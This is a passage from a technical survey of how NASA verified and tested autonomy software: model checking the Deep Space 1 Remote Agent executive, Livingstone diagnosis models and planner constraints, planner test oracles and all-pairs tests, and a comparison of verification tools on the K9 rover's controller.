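The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed, nor in thousands of runs of the same race on various ground computers. The order in which threads run depends on the operating system and on what else the computer is doing, so repeated ground tests may keep producing similar timings while the flight computer produces a new one.

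The programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they thought it had not been tested enough and the failure seemed very unlikely to recur. The project had been similarly cautious before the flight. From January 1999 a review board had to approve every correction to Remote Agent, because each one altered software that had already been through several rounds of tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Even an error that took only a few lines to fix was much easier to correct if it was found in 1997 rather than 1999.

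On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour experiment with the faulty code still in place. The deadlock did not recur, although a message about the engine's state was lost because of an unrelated problem. The first experiment had achieved about 70% of the test objectives, and the second achieved the rest. According to JPL, Remote Agent responded correctly to four simulated faults across the two experiments.

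### The weekend experiment

That same Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the verification group at Ames the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error with formal methods. The group decided to finish by Monday, before the people who knew the answer came back from mission control. The group called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the team that had debugged the failure, though they knew that the problem involved communication between the planner and executive processes.

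They split into two groups. The front-end group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious-looking lines. On Saturday afternoon it passed these lines to the back-end group and explained the data structures, but did not say where it thought the error was. The back-end group spent most of its time understanding the code. By Sunday morning it had a small model, and the model checker reported the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

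For this they used Java PathFinder, which the Ames group had started after the 1997 study to avoid writing models by hand. Its first version translated Java programs into Promela so that Spin could check them. It looked for deadlocks by default, so users didn't need to write a temporal formula for that. They could also add assertions to the program or state properties in temporal logic. The translator handled a large part of Java, including threads and exceptions, and the group had already applied it to a 1,500-line game server and two NASA data-transfer protocols.

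But Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so the group still had to rewrite the suspect code by hand, this time in Java. The event counter was also a problem because it can increase without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. Their quick solution was to make it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If exactly three events arrive between two comparisons, the count in the model is unchanged, while the real count would have risen by three. The model can therefore go to sleep where the real program would not, and a deadlock found that way would be spurious. The deadlock they found needs only one missed event, so it does not depend on this flaw.

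The group later produced a safer version with a tool for predicate abstraction. The user told the tool to replace the counters with certain true-or-false facts about them, such as whether a thread's stored count equals the event's current count. The tool rewrote each instruction in terms of these facts. For example, if the counts were equal, adding one to the current count made "equal" false. Where the facts did not determine the new value, the abstract program allowed both true and false. An automatic logic checker confirmed each step, so the abstraction could not omit any behaviour of the Java program. The user still had to choose which facts to keep, and a poor choice would make the abstract program too crude to prove anything useful.

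### How much the two studies prove

In his slides on this work, *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur asked whether verification could have found the flight error and answered "V&V found it... two years ago!" The 1997 study had found the same type of mistake, but the programmers wrote the faulty flight code after the study ended, so Spin could not have found that specific error then. Havelund and colleagues said so, and added that the study's purpose was to evaluate the technique and that they had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive.

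The weekend experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the group knew that there was an error and roughly what kind of communication it involved. People chose the 700 lines, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. The model checker turned a suspicion into a demonstrated failure within a couple of days. That is useful, but the experiment does not show whether anyone would have selected those lines before the flight. Since the pattern was so recognisable, searching new code for it after 1997 might have prevented the deadlock without further model checking.

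The 1997 study is better evidence that model checking can find unknown errors. Nobody had told the group where to look within the core services, and the errors it found there were new to the programmers. Every error in the model was also an error in the Lisp code. But the group simplified the code informally, which may have removed other errors, so finding no errors in the model would not have proved the Lisp code correct.

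The other limitation was the effort that modeling required. The group spent 12 person-weeks building a model that Spin could search in seconds, and the model covered only part of one of Remote Agent's three components. Pecheur identified this effort as the general problem with model checking software at the time, and as the reason verification specialists did most model checking separately from the engineers developing the software.

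Remote Agent consisted of general reasoning engines and models of a particular spacecraft. The team had concentrated its formal test programme on the models, assuming that this would exercise the engines as well. After the deadlock, Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on the logic of the engines, especially those with many threads, like the executive. This would be expensive, but they noted that several missions could share the cost because an engine stays the same from one mission to the next.

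### Model checking of flight software since then

JPL later used Spin on a larger scale for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. The rover's software ran 120 tasks in parallel. In *Mars Code*, Holzmann (2014) described checks on several critical components, including the file system and the program that decides which of two computers takes control at start-up. These checks found several weaknesses, which the developers removed before launch.

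The engineers also had a tool that extracted models from C code, greatly reducing the work that had taken up most of the 1997 study. Holzmann illustrated the saving with a published algorithm for a queue shared by several threads. It came with a four-page summary of a proof, but both the algorithm and the proof were wrong. A student exposed the flaws by trying to formalise the proof with a theorem prover, which reportedly took several months. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could find them in less than two days, most of it spent writing the model. With automatic extraction, the work took minutes.

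Curiosity was an exception, though. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reviewed the autonomous software NASA had flown since Remote Agent and found that most projects relied on testing and human review. They seldom used formal methods beyond static analysis. The same was true of the planner, about 56,000 lines long, that JPL was preparing for the Perseverance rover.

Chien gave four reasons. Engineers have to write formal specifications that have little use outside verification and may themselves be wrong. Space software has to deal with time, geometry and continuously changing resources, which are hard to represent. The searches are often too large to complete. Good results also still take unusual expertise, such as that of the world-class specialists who did the work on Curiosity.

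By 2025, model checkers could handle some large spacecraft designs without manual simplification. In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (2025), Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center modeled how a satellite switches between operating modes and enlarged the model step by step. Each component was a state machine, with rules forbidding certain combinations of states, such as the spacecraft operating while its payload is off. The largest version had 254 machines and about 6 × 10⁷⁸ states, yet the symbolic checker NuSMV searched it for deadlocks in under a minute on a workstation. Spin, which stores states individually, could handle only 27 machines.

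Checking became much harder when the machines sent each other messages that could wait in a queue. The best checker then ran out of memory beyond 26 to 37 machines, depending on the length of the queue. Remote Agent was closer to this case, because its threads depended on signals from each other. The experiment also concerned early designs, which would probably leave out a detail like the executive's missing critical section. Among the earlier space projects that Chrszon and colleagues reviewed, only two, including Curiosity, reported checking the software during development.

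Other tools check the code itself. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) covers a model checker for C and C++ programs. The tool can also measure how thoroughly tests cover a program's branches, as the standard for airborne software requires. In a project with Lockheed Martin, engineers used it to verify specifications derived from plain-language requirements, with accuracy comparable to NASA's CoCoSim tool.

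Building the model, which took the most work in 1997, also takes much less work now. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that writes formal specifications for existing code and then model-checks them. It reported 136 bugs in 14 systems. For 134 of them, it reproduced the violation in the real code and wrote a test for it, which largely removes the worry that the errors exist only in the model. The other two had no severe effects because the surrounding system masked them.

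The examples include software for network switches and a library for running programs in parallel, but no flight software. Specula found two bugs in the parallel library that, like the one that stopped Remote Agent, appear only when threads interleave in a particular order. The run took about six hours of computing time, and people needed another hour and a half to confirm the results.

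## The Remote Agent's diagnosis models and plans: checking knowledge stored as data

Remote Agent's planner and its diagnosis engine, Livingstone, each reasoned from a declarative model of the spacecraft. The planner's model contained constraints on activities, such as which ones must follow others. Livingstone's model described how each component worked and how it could fail.

Because such a model is data, engineers can give it to a model checker as well as to the reasoning engine. A Livingstone model is already abstract, with only a few possible values for each variable, so a program can translate it directly. Engineers had needed weeks to simplify the executive's Lisp code by hand.

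### What a verified model leaves open

Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, described a translator that converts Livingstone models for the symbolic model checker SMV. They left out Livingstone's engine because describing its algorithms and large data structures in SMV's language would have been slow and error-prone, and would have severely limited what SMV could search. They argued that developers could trust the engine as C programmers trust their compiler, since the engine hardly changes between applications and its designers can verify it once. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the engine's correctness as an assumption. General-purpose code can contain serious mistakes. The executive's deadlock, for example, came from such code rather than from a description of the spacecraft.

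A correct engine can still give a wrong diagnosis if the model does not match the device. Suppose a model requires zero flow through a closed valve and has no failure mode for a leak. If the real valve leaks, Livingstone has to attribute the flow reading to something else, perhaps a fault in a healthy sensor. Model checking cannot reveal this mistake, because closed valves never leak in the model. Finding it is a validation problem and requires someone who knows the hardware.

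Pecheur pointed out two more ways a system can fail even with a good model and a sound engine. Planning and diagnosis can take so much computation that engines rely on heuristics, which may miss a solution that exists. The sensors may also provide too little information to identify a fault. He proposed checking the engine and model together by "analytic testing", which runs the real engine in a simulator. A search algorithm like a model checker's chooses which faults to inject, then backtracks to try others. This avoids any translation, but real code runs so much more slowly than an abstract model that the search could cover only a few typical mission scenarios.

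### Livingstone's models and the three translations

Pecheur and Simmons used a valve to show what a Livingstone model contains. The flow through the valve can be off, low, nominal or high. The valve has two normal modes, open and closed, and two failure modes, stuck open and stuck closed. Each mode has constraints on the variables and a list of transitions to other modes. In closed mode, for example, the flow must be off, and an "open" command moves the valve to open mode. The valve can fail at any moment, in any mode.

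Livingstone tracks the commands sent to the spacecraft and uses the model to predict what the sensors should show. If the readings differ from the prediction, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits the readings. If the valve receives an "open" command and there is still no flow, "stuck closed" is one candidate. An expert system would need a rule for this case, but Livingstone infers the possible fault from the description of the valve.

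The model is hard to write because its many separate statements have to fit together. In each mode, exactly one transition condition should hold at each step. Suppose one statement moves a closed valve to open mode on an "open" command, and another keeps it closed whenever the tank is empty. If the command arrives when the tank is empty, the model requires the valve to be both open and closed at the next step, which is impossible. If no condition holds, the model does not determine what happens next. Pecheur and Simmons called such errors a prime source of trouble for designers of Livingstone models.

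Their translator, a Lisp program of about 4,000 lines, let the designers look for these errors without reading or writing SMV's language. It made three kinds of translation. The first converted the model. The valve's transition from closed to open, for example, became

(mode = closed ∧ cmd = open) → (next(mode) = open ∨ next(mode) ∈ faults),

meaning that a closed valve that receives an "open" command will next be either open or in a failure mode. This step was fairly simple because Livingstone and SMV both update all components at the same time. The main difficulty was that they named variables differently, so the translator built a dictionary of corresponding names.

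The second translation converted the property to be checked, which the designer wrote in the same style as the model. One example was

AG (¬broken → EF flow = high).

AG means "in every reachable state", and EF means "some possible execution leads to a state where". The formula requires that high flow is still achievable from any reachable state without a failure. It belongs to a branching-time logic. Linear temporal logic describes one execution at a time, so it cannot express the requirement that high flow remains possible.

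Designers could also choose ready-made properties, for instance that a component can reach each of its modes, or that no two transition conditions hold at once. They could include rough failure probabilities as well. The translator represented a probability of 10⁻³ as 3, so two independent failures with that probability added up to 6, which stood for one in a million.

The third translation turned SMV's counterexamples back into the designer's terms, using the same dictionary. A counterexample lists the states that lead to a violation but does not identify which of their many variables matter, so the designer still had to find the cause. Pecheur and Simmons were exploring visual displays and automatic causal explanations to help the designer do this.

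They applied the translator to Livingstone's full model of Deep Space 1, which was several thousand lines long. They checked the transition conditions and whether each mode was reachable, and found several bugs that extensive testing had missed. They described these bugs as minor, so the result is good evidence that the method works on a real model, but weaker evidence that it prevented a serious failure.

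### Searching 10⁵⁰ states

Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant that would make spacecraft propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. They could check, for example, whether the plant could reach normal operating conditions and recover from failures. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV processed it in less than a minute.

A checker that visited a billion states a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to visit 10⁵⁰ states. SMV avoids this by using conditions that each describe a whole set of states. For example, 166 yes-or-no variables have about 10⁵⁰ combinations, and the condition "valve 1 is open" selects half of them with a single test. SMV stores each condition as a binary decision diagram, a chart that tests one variable after another and merges branches that lead to the same result. It calculates all the next states at once by combining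 a diagram of the current states with a diagram of the possible transitions.

The time this takes depends on the size of the diagrams, not directly on the number of states. In the worst case the diagrams also grow exponentially, and their size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. Suppose a condition requires two rows of 20 switches to match. A diagram that tests the switches in matching pairs stays small, because the settings of a pair no longer matter once they have been compared. If the diagram tests the whole first row before the second, it has to distinguish all 2²⁰ possible settings of that row, about a million. The result for the propellant plant relied on reordering the variables in this way.

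The plant model's structure also made it easier to check. Most of its components were passive devices, such as tanks, valves and sensors, that respond to commands but do not follow long procedures. Each state had a huge number of successors because many commands and failures were possible at any step. But every state was within three transitions of the start, so SMV needed only a few rounds of calculation, each covering an enormous set of states. The figure of 10⁵⁰ is therefore a poor measure of the check's difficulty. A program with far fewer states can be harder to check if its errors depend on long sequences of events.

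### Whether the sensors can tell two faults apart

Livingstone cannot reliably identify a fault if another fault produces the same readings. A device is diagnosable for two conditions, such as two different faults, if an ideal diagnosis system could always use the commands and sensor readings to rule out at least one of them. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, showed how to check diagnosability before the device is used.

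Let c₁ and c₂ be the sets of states in which the first and second conditions hold, and let B be the set of all states that fit the commands and readings so far. The conditions are diagnosable if, for every possible history,

B ∩ c₁ = ∅ or B ∩ c₂ = ∅.

This fails exactly when there is a critical pair, meaning two executions with the same commands and readings, one ending in c₁ and the other in c₂. Any diagnosis that considers every possibility must then include both conditions. If there is no critical pair, a system that tracks every state consistent with the evidence will never confuse the two.

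Cimatti and colleagues used an example with two valves. When the solenoid valve opens, it lets gas push the pneumatic valve open against a spring. The pneumatic valve controls the supply to an engine and has two sensors, one for its open position and one for its closed position. The solenoid valve has no sensor. Suppose both valves start closed, the controller sends an "open" command to the solenoid valve, and one of the valves is stuck:

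| | Execution 1 | Execution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Solenoid valve stuck closed | Pneumatic valve stuck closed |
| Command | Open | Open |
| Solenoid valve (hidden) | Closed | Open |
| Pneumatic valve (hidden) | Closed | Closed |
| Open-position sensor | Off | Off |
| Closed-position sensor | On | On |

Everything the diagnosis system can observe is the same in both executions, so they form a critical pair. The system can tell that something is wrong but not which valve is at fault, and no improvement to its reasoning would help.

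To find such pairs automatically, Cimatti and colleagues put two copies of the device's model side by side, gave them the same commands and required their sensor readings to match. A model checker then looked for an execution of this double model that satisfied

◇(copy 1 is in c₁ ∧ copy 2 is in c₂).

Here c₁ means that the solenoid valve is stuck closed, and c₂ means that the pneumatic valve is stuck closed. Any execution the checker finds is a critical pair. This reduces the question of what an observer can infer to a search for a reachable state, which existing model checkers can perform.

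Suppose the designers add a position sensor to the solenoid valve. After the "open" command, it reads "closed" in execution 1 and "open" in execution 2, so the double model excludes this pair. But before any command, both valves are supposed to be closed, and a stuck valve looks the same as a healthy one. The new sensor could also be faulty. It is unreasonable to expect a correct diagnosis in every such case, so the analyst also specifies a context, for example that the controller has sent an "open" command and at most one failure has occurred. Analysts seldom know the right context in advance. Cimatti and colleagues refined theirs by examining critical pairs and deciding whether each one showed a real problem or a context that was too loose.

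They tested the method on Livingstone's model of the main propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model had about 800 variables. Copying it nearly doubled that number, but removing equivalent variables reduced the total to about 600. Checkers based on binary decision diagrams had worked well on single copies of such models, but they produced no answer for the doubled model after 24 hours.

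A different symbolic method solved every problem in less than two seconds. It used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes an execution of limited length that ends in the forbidden state, so a solution is a counterexample. This works well when all states are only a few steps from the start. The checker combined this search with induction to rule out longer counterexamples. The work also exposed a missing statement in the X-34 model, even though its developers had tested the model repeatedly.

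A positive result means that the sensors provide enough information, but Livingstone could still use it incorrectly. Cimatti and colleagues also assumed that the model matched the device, and did not consider how likely each explanation was. Livingstone ranks explanations by likelihood, so it might still make a good guess when two faults look the same. *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, 2005) expressed diagnosability in a logic of knowledge, in terms of what an agent can know from what it observes, and reported early experiments on Livingstone models.

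### Model checking the planner's constraints

The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within its time limit. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, wrote that ideally one would prove that the planner's model guarantees every requirement. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements but that no general method could exist.

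Researchers at Ames began with a small planner model of a robot. They translated its constraints by hand for three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took about 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took around 30 seconds. According to Pecheur, SMV could express the constraints directly and handle many loosely constrained states at once, whereas the others had to list the states and transitions one by one.

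The translation ignored time, however, a serious omission because a planner's constraints also cover how long activities last. The Ames researchers continued with Uppaal, a model checker that can represent time, but in 2000 Pecheur thought such tools could not handle models of realistic size. The experiment showed that model checking could find mistakes in planning constraints, but it did not cover the full Deep Space 1 model.

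### Checking each plan with a database

For the flight planner, the team relied on checking finished plans. This is much easier than finding a plan, because the checker only tests the constraints on one arrangement of activities, while the planner searches through a vast number of them. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, described a test oracle (a program that decides whether an output is correct) that loaded each plan into a database and turned each constraint into a query.

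For example, one constraint required the spacecraft to thrust immediately before and after every idle period of its ion engine. The oracle checked the two halves separately so that it could locate any error more precisely. In logical notation, the second half is

∀x (Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y))),

where "meets" means that x ends at exactly the moment y begins. If an idle period ended at 10:00 and the next period of thrust began at 10:05, the query would report an error.

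There were more than 200 such constraints, and they kept changing, so Feather and Smith wrote a program to translate them. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the team checked thousands of plans during testing.

The planning experts wanted more detail than a pass or fail result. A plan with no idle periods satisfies the constraint above without testing it, so the oracle distinguished such cases from real passes. It also reported which activities satisfied each constraint and which conditions depended on activities after the end of the plan. These details helped the testers see which constraints a set of plans had exercised.

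The oracle itself could be wrong, and if it missed errors, that would be especially hard to notice. Each plan provided a cross-check, because it recorded which constraints the planner had considered for each activity. If these differed from the constraints the oracle applied, at least one of the two programs was wrong. Feather also deliberately inserted errors into real plans to see whether the oracle caught them.

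Even a perfect oracle of this kind can only show that the planner followed its own model. If a constraint in the model is missing or wrong, the oracle will contain the same mistake. Smith and colleagues therefore wrote a small set of additional requirements in logic and asked spacecraft engineers to review them in English. The planner's language was so limited that expressing one simple requirement sometimes took several constraints. The database language was more flexible, so they could write the original requirement as a single query and check whether the constraints together enforced it. Mistakes could still go undetected if the engineers overlooked a requirement or the English did not match the logic.

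### Choosing a few hundred tests from billions

An oracle makes it easier to judge the result of each test, but testers still have to choose which tests to run. Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera and the duration of turns. They tested only two to ten values of each parameter, but these still have about 30 billion combinations, some of which could not occur in practice.

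They used all-pairs testing, which covers every combination of values for any two parameters but not every combination of three or more. With three parameters that each have two values, there are eight combinations, and four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Camera switch | Camera healthy | Thrust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Yes | 6 |
| 2 | Off | No | 12 |
| 3 | Ready | Yes | 12 |
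| 4 | Ready | No | 6 |

Any pair of values from two different columns appears in one of the four rows. A bug that occurs whenever the camera is ready and unhealthy will appear in test 4. But if the bug also requires a thrust level of 12, none of the four tests will trigger it. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred tests can cover all pairs even for 80 parameters.

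All-pairs tests differ from a normal case in many ways at once, which makes failures hard to explain. So the team added an "all-values" set, in which each test changed only one value from a case known to work. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) tests. The 126 all-pairs tests, 119 all-values tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces add up to 267, although Smith and colleagues gave the total as 289.

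They also counted the bugs that each approach found:

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Found only after adding all-pairs tests | Found only in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The simpler all-values tests found most of the bugs. All-pairs tests were most useful for finding cases where the planner ran out of time, probably because these often depended on several constraints interacting. Together, the two sets of tests found 88% of the known bugs in the first two rows but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. The true proportions may be lower, since there may be bugs that no test found.

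The all-pairs tests missed a bug that depended on three durations: how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained before the next navigation session, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by chance. Covering all combinations of three values might also have missed it, because the bug required particular durations that the testers might not have chosen. Smith and colleagues wanted a way to derive such critical values from the planner's model instead of relying on a tester's intuition.

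A full round of planner tests took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the tests and the oracle took only 0.1 of those, so computer time was not the main limitation. Updating and debugging the tests took 3, largely because the planner's inputs and interfaces kept changing, and reviewing the results took 1.5.

### Testing before the flight

The planner tests were part of a larger programme for the whole of Remote Agent. The most realistic test equipment was scarce and could not run faster than real time, and the team could fit only ten tests into four weeks on one such testbed. Nayak and colleagues therefore described a pyramid of tests, with many on simple equipment and few on hardware like the spacecraft's:

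| Platform | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Babybeds and radbed | Ordinary or flight processors, with the team's own simulators | About 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting state, hundreds of likely failures for Livingstone, and 20 scenarios for the whole system |
| Papabed | Flight processor, with Deep Space 1's official simulators | Six scenarios in which something went wrong |
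| Hotbench and testbed | Flight computers connected to spare flight hardware where possible | The normal scenarios and a few health and safety requirements |

The babybeds could run seven times faster than real time, and the team repeated the tests on the simple platforms after each major software release. They found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. The six papabed scenarios revealed no bugs, which Nayak and colleagues attributed to the earlier testing. In the trade press, McHale quoted Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, as saying the team ran the program about 3,000 times before the flight.

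The pyramid relied on the assumption that results from simple equipment would also hold on the spacecraft. This was reasonable for Remote Agent's responses to messages, because the interfaces were the same on every platform, but less reliable for errors that depended on timing, such as the executive's deadlock.

The planner tests also depended on assumptions about the mission. They allowed for turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. A late change in March 1999 compressed the experiment into two days, which removed the slack between activities. As a result, the planner had to undo and revise its choices more often and sometimes ran out of time.

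It was too late to redesign all the tests, so the team concentrated on cases where a failure forced the planner to make a new plan partway through. They used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests revealed two new bugs. The team estimated that the planner would still fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

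In flight, the planner's search soon diverged from the one the team had seen on the ground. The team later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid goals differed from the papabed's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one they had tested. It still produced a correct plan and showed no faults during the experiment.

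## The K9 rover: run-time monitoring and a comparison of tools

A correct plan can still fail if the software that carries it out is faulty. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center studied such software on K9, an experimental rover for testing autonomy programs meant for planets such as Mars. K9 received a flexible plan instead of a detailed sequence of commands, and its on-board controller decided exactly when to act and what to do after a failure.

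The controller was about 35,000 lines of C++. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues counted about 9,600 of those lines as core functions. The controller's main parts ran as separate threads. One interpreted the plan, another sent commands to the rover's hardware, and others kept time and watched for changes in the rover's state.

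Artho, Barringer and colleagues (2005) described the plan language in *Combining test case generation and runtime verification*. A plan consists of tasks, which are single actions such as a drive, and blocks, which group tasks to run in order. Each task or block can have one time window in which it must start and another in which it must end, and it fails if it misses either. A failure normally stops the enclosing block and can stop the whole plan, but a "continue-on-failure" flag makes the controller go on to the next item. The right behaviour depends on the plan and on how long each action takes, so testers have to cover many combinations.

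### Predicting errors that did not happen

The controller's threads could also interfere with each other, regardless of which plan it was executing. Java PathExplorer, the run-time monitor for Java programs, checked the trace of a single run for signs of such interference, even if nothing had gone wrong in that run.

Suppose thread 1 takes lock A and then lock B, and releases both. Thread 2 then takes B and then A, and releases both. This run finishes normally. But with slightly different timing, thread 1 could take A and thread 2 could take B before either took its second lock. Each would then wait forever for the lock the other held.

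The monitor detects this danger by recording the order in which each thread takes its locks. Thread 1 took B while holding A, so the monitor draws an arrow from A to B. Thread 2 took A while holding B, so the monitor draws another from B to A. The two arrows form a cycle, and the monitor reports a possible deadlock. The deadlock occurs only with certain timing, but the monitor can detect the cycle in almost any run in which both threads use their locks.

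The warning may be false because lock order alone doesn't determine how the threads can run. If thread 1 always starts thread 2 after releasing both locks, the two can never compete for them, but the arrows still form a cycle. Someone has to read the code to find out whether the deadlock is possible.

The method also misses deadlocks that do not involve a cycle of locks, such as Remote Agent's, which came from a missed event.

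Java PathExplorer used an algorithm called Eraser to detect data races, in which several threads use a variable at the same time and at least one changes it. For each variable, Eraser keeps a list of the locks that have been held during every access so far. If one thread uses the variable while holding locks A and B, and another while holding B and C, only B remains on the list. If a third access then takes place under A alone, the list is empty and the monitor reports a possible race.

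Eraser checks one variable at a time, so it can miss errors that involve several. For example, a thread might update a rover's x coordinate under a lock, release the lock, and take it again to update y. Another thread that reads both coordinates between the two updates gets a position the rover was never in, even though a lock protected every access. Artho and colleagues had a separate algorithm for these "high-level" data races.

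### Four teams and ten planted errors

Brat and colleagues compared run-time analysis with other methods in a controlled experiment on the K9 controller. They recruited four Ames computer scientists and four doctoral students on summer internships, and assigned two people to each method. One team used ordinary testing, another used the static analyser PolySpace Verifier, and a third used the model checker Java PathFinder, which could by then check Java programs directly. The fourth team, assigned to run-time analysis, used Java PathExplorer and DBRover, a commercial tool that checks a running program against temporal formulas with time limits.

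The tools could not read C++, so the organisers translated the core of the controller into about 7,300 lines of Java and 4,500 lines of C, simplifying some parts. They then reinserted 12 errors that the developers had made and corrected. They used one in training, and another was in code that could never run, which left ten.

After three days of training, the teams received three successive versions of the program, as they might in a real project. Each version contained seven known errors: two deadlocks, one data race and four mistakes in carrying out plans. The teams had 16 hours for each version and reported hourly how they had spent their time. They could communicate with the organisers only through a mailing list, to prevent accidental hints.

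The static analysis team worked on the C version and looked for different errors, so Brat and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The other three teams had the following results:

| Planted error | Testing | Run-time analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock, in version 2 only | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock, in version 3 only | Missed | Missed | Found |
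| Data race, in all versions | Missed | Found in every version | Found in version 3 |
| Plan errors | Did well, but missed two caused by malformed plans | Did best | Found few at first |

The results for deadlocks and races fit what each tool was designed to do. Java PathExplorer missed the most complex deadlock because that deadlock did not involve a cycle of locks. The tool found every planted error of the kinds it could detect, usually within a day of the team receiving a new version, and gave no false alarms. Its users only had to run the program on a few plans and read the code behind each warning.

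Model checking took more preparation. The organisers had supplied a model of time in which any operation involving time could have any result. The team spent hours on the first reported error before concluding that the execution was impossible. They then wrote a more realistic model, in which the clock either stayed still or moved forward by a random amount, up to a maximum. This reduced the false alarms but could hide real errors. The checker was slow on a program of this size and ran almost continuously during the last two versions. But the team spent less time on preparation after the first version, so the initial work could take up a smaller share of a long project.

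The plan errors are weaker evidence for run-time monitoring than the table suggests. The run-time team found many of them by printing the controller's actions and comparing them with what they expected, much as the testers did. They used DBRover less than the organisers had asked, because on small plans reading the output was quicker than writing formulas. One member was also unusually good at finding errors by reading code. With only two people on each team, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of individual skill.

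The choice of errors may also have affected the ranking. Brat and colleagues acknowledged that errors from the project's history are probably easier to find by traditional methods, since the developers had already found them. This would favour testing. But the organisers also excluded 18 errors that the teams reported and nobody had planted, three of them deadlocks, because they could not tell whether some were duplicates. This probably made model checking look better, since it found only two of the 18, both of which another team also found, while testing and run-time analysis found many. The testers found two of the deadlocks by changing thread priorities and adding pauses.

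The static analysis team struggled with the number of PolySpace's orange warnings, which mark possible errors. An analysis typically took eight hours, and one took 23. The team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. But by reading the code closely to sort the warnings, they also found four logic errors that PolySpace could not have detected.

Brat and colleagues said that their results could not be generalised and did not support statistically valid conclusions. Mahtab (2004), in *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, nevertheless took the experiment as evidence that automatic verification tools have a real benefit over manual testing. This conclusion is reasonable for deadlocks and data races, where the tools found errors that the testers missed and the difference has a clear explanation. It is much less certain for mistakes in carrying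 out plans.

### Generating each plan together with its properties

The experiment suggested a way to combine the methods. The testers had tried malformed plans, but not systematically, and so missed two errors. The run-time team had a monitor for temporal properties but did not want to write formulas for every plan. The Ames group therefore automated both plan generation and the writing of properties. Artho and colleagues described the resulting system, which generates a plan, derives properties from it, runs the controller on the plan in a simulator and checks the trace against the properties.

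The group generated plans with a short Java program that builds a plan through a series of open choices, such as whether to add a task or a block. The last line asserts that execution can never reach it. Java PathFinder searches the choices for counterexamples to this assertion, and each one it finds is a complete plan. The user limits the number of tasks and blocks to keep the search finite.

The program represents times by symbols instead of trying every number. If a task's start window runs from s₁ to s₂ and its end window from e₁ to e₂, the constraints include

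0 ≤ s₁ < s₂, e₁ < e₂ and s₁ ≤ e₁.

PathFinder abandoned any plan whose constraints contradicted each other and tried another. For the remaining plans, a solver found numbers that satisfied the constraints. The solver took the first solution it found, so the tests did not deliberately include borderline cases, such as an action that ends exactly at its time limit. The constraints also excluded malformed plans, such as one with a window that closes before it opens, so testing the controller's response to such plans would require looser constraints.

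The same Java program generates the properties for each plan from the rules of the plan language. For example, if a task lacks the continue-on-failure flag, its failure must prevent the next task in the block from starting. Generating properties for each plan is easier than writing one specification that covers every possible plan, because the program already has the plan's tasks and their time limits.

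EAGLE, a temporal logic with its own monitoring program, checks the trace. Its users can define operators in terms of what must hold now and what must hold next:

Always(f) = f ∧ ○Always(f)

Eventually(f) = f ∨ ○Eventually(f)

After each event, EAGLE works out what the rest of the trace must satisfy, so it does not need to revisit earlier events. When the trace ends, an "always" property that no event has violated counts as true, and an "eventually" property that remains unsatisfied counts as false. Each test has a definite end, so an awaited event cannot arrive later.

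Consider an invented plan with one drive, which must end between 10 and 16 seconds after it starts. The property is

□(start(drive) → (◇[10,16] end(drive) ∨ ◇fail(drive))).

Here "end" means a successful end, and ◇[10,16] means "at some point between 10 and 16 seconds from now". Suppose the simulated drive takes only five seconds:

| Time | Event | What the rest of the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
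| 0 s | Plan starts | Nothing yet |
| 2 s | Drive starts | A successful end between 12 and 18 s, or a failure at any time |
| 7 s | Drive ends successfully | A failure, because the successful end came too early |
| 8 s | Plan ends successfully | A failure |
| End of trace | | No failure came, so the trace violates the property |

The controller should have reported that the drive failed. An upper limit alone would not have revealed the mistake, since the drive ended well before 18 seconds.

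The first use of the system exposed this kind of flaw in K9's controller. The developers had forgotten to enforce the minimum durations of actions. For one generated plan, a formula predicted a failure, but the controller reported success. The developers did not correct the flaw immediately, and it appeared again, outside the simulator, when they tried the rover in the field.

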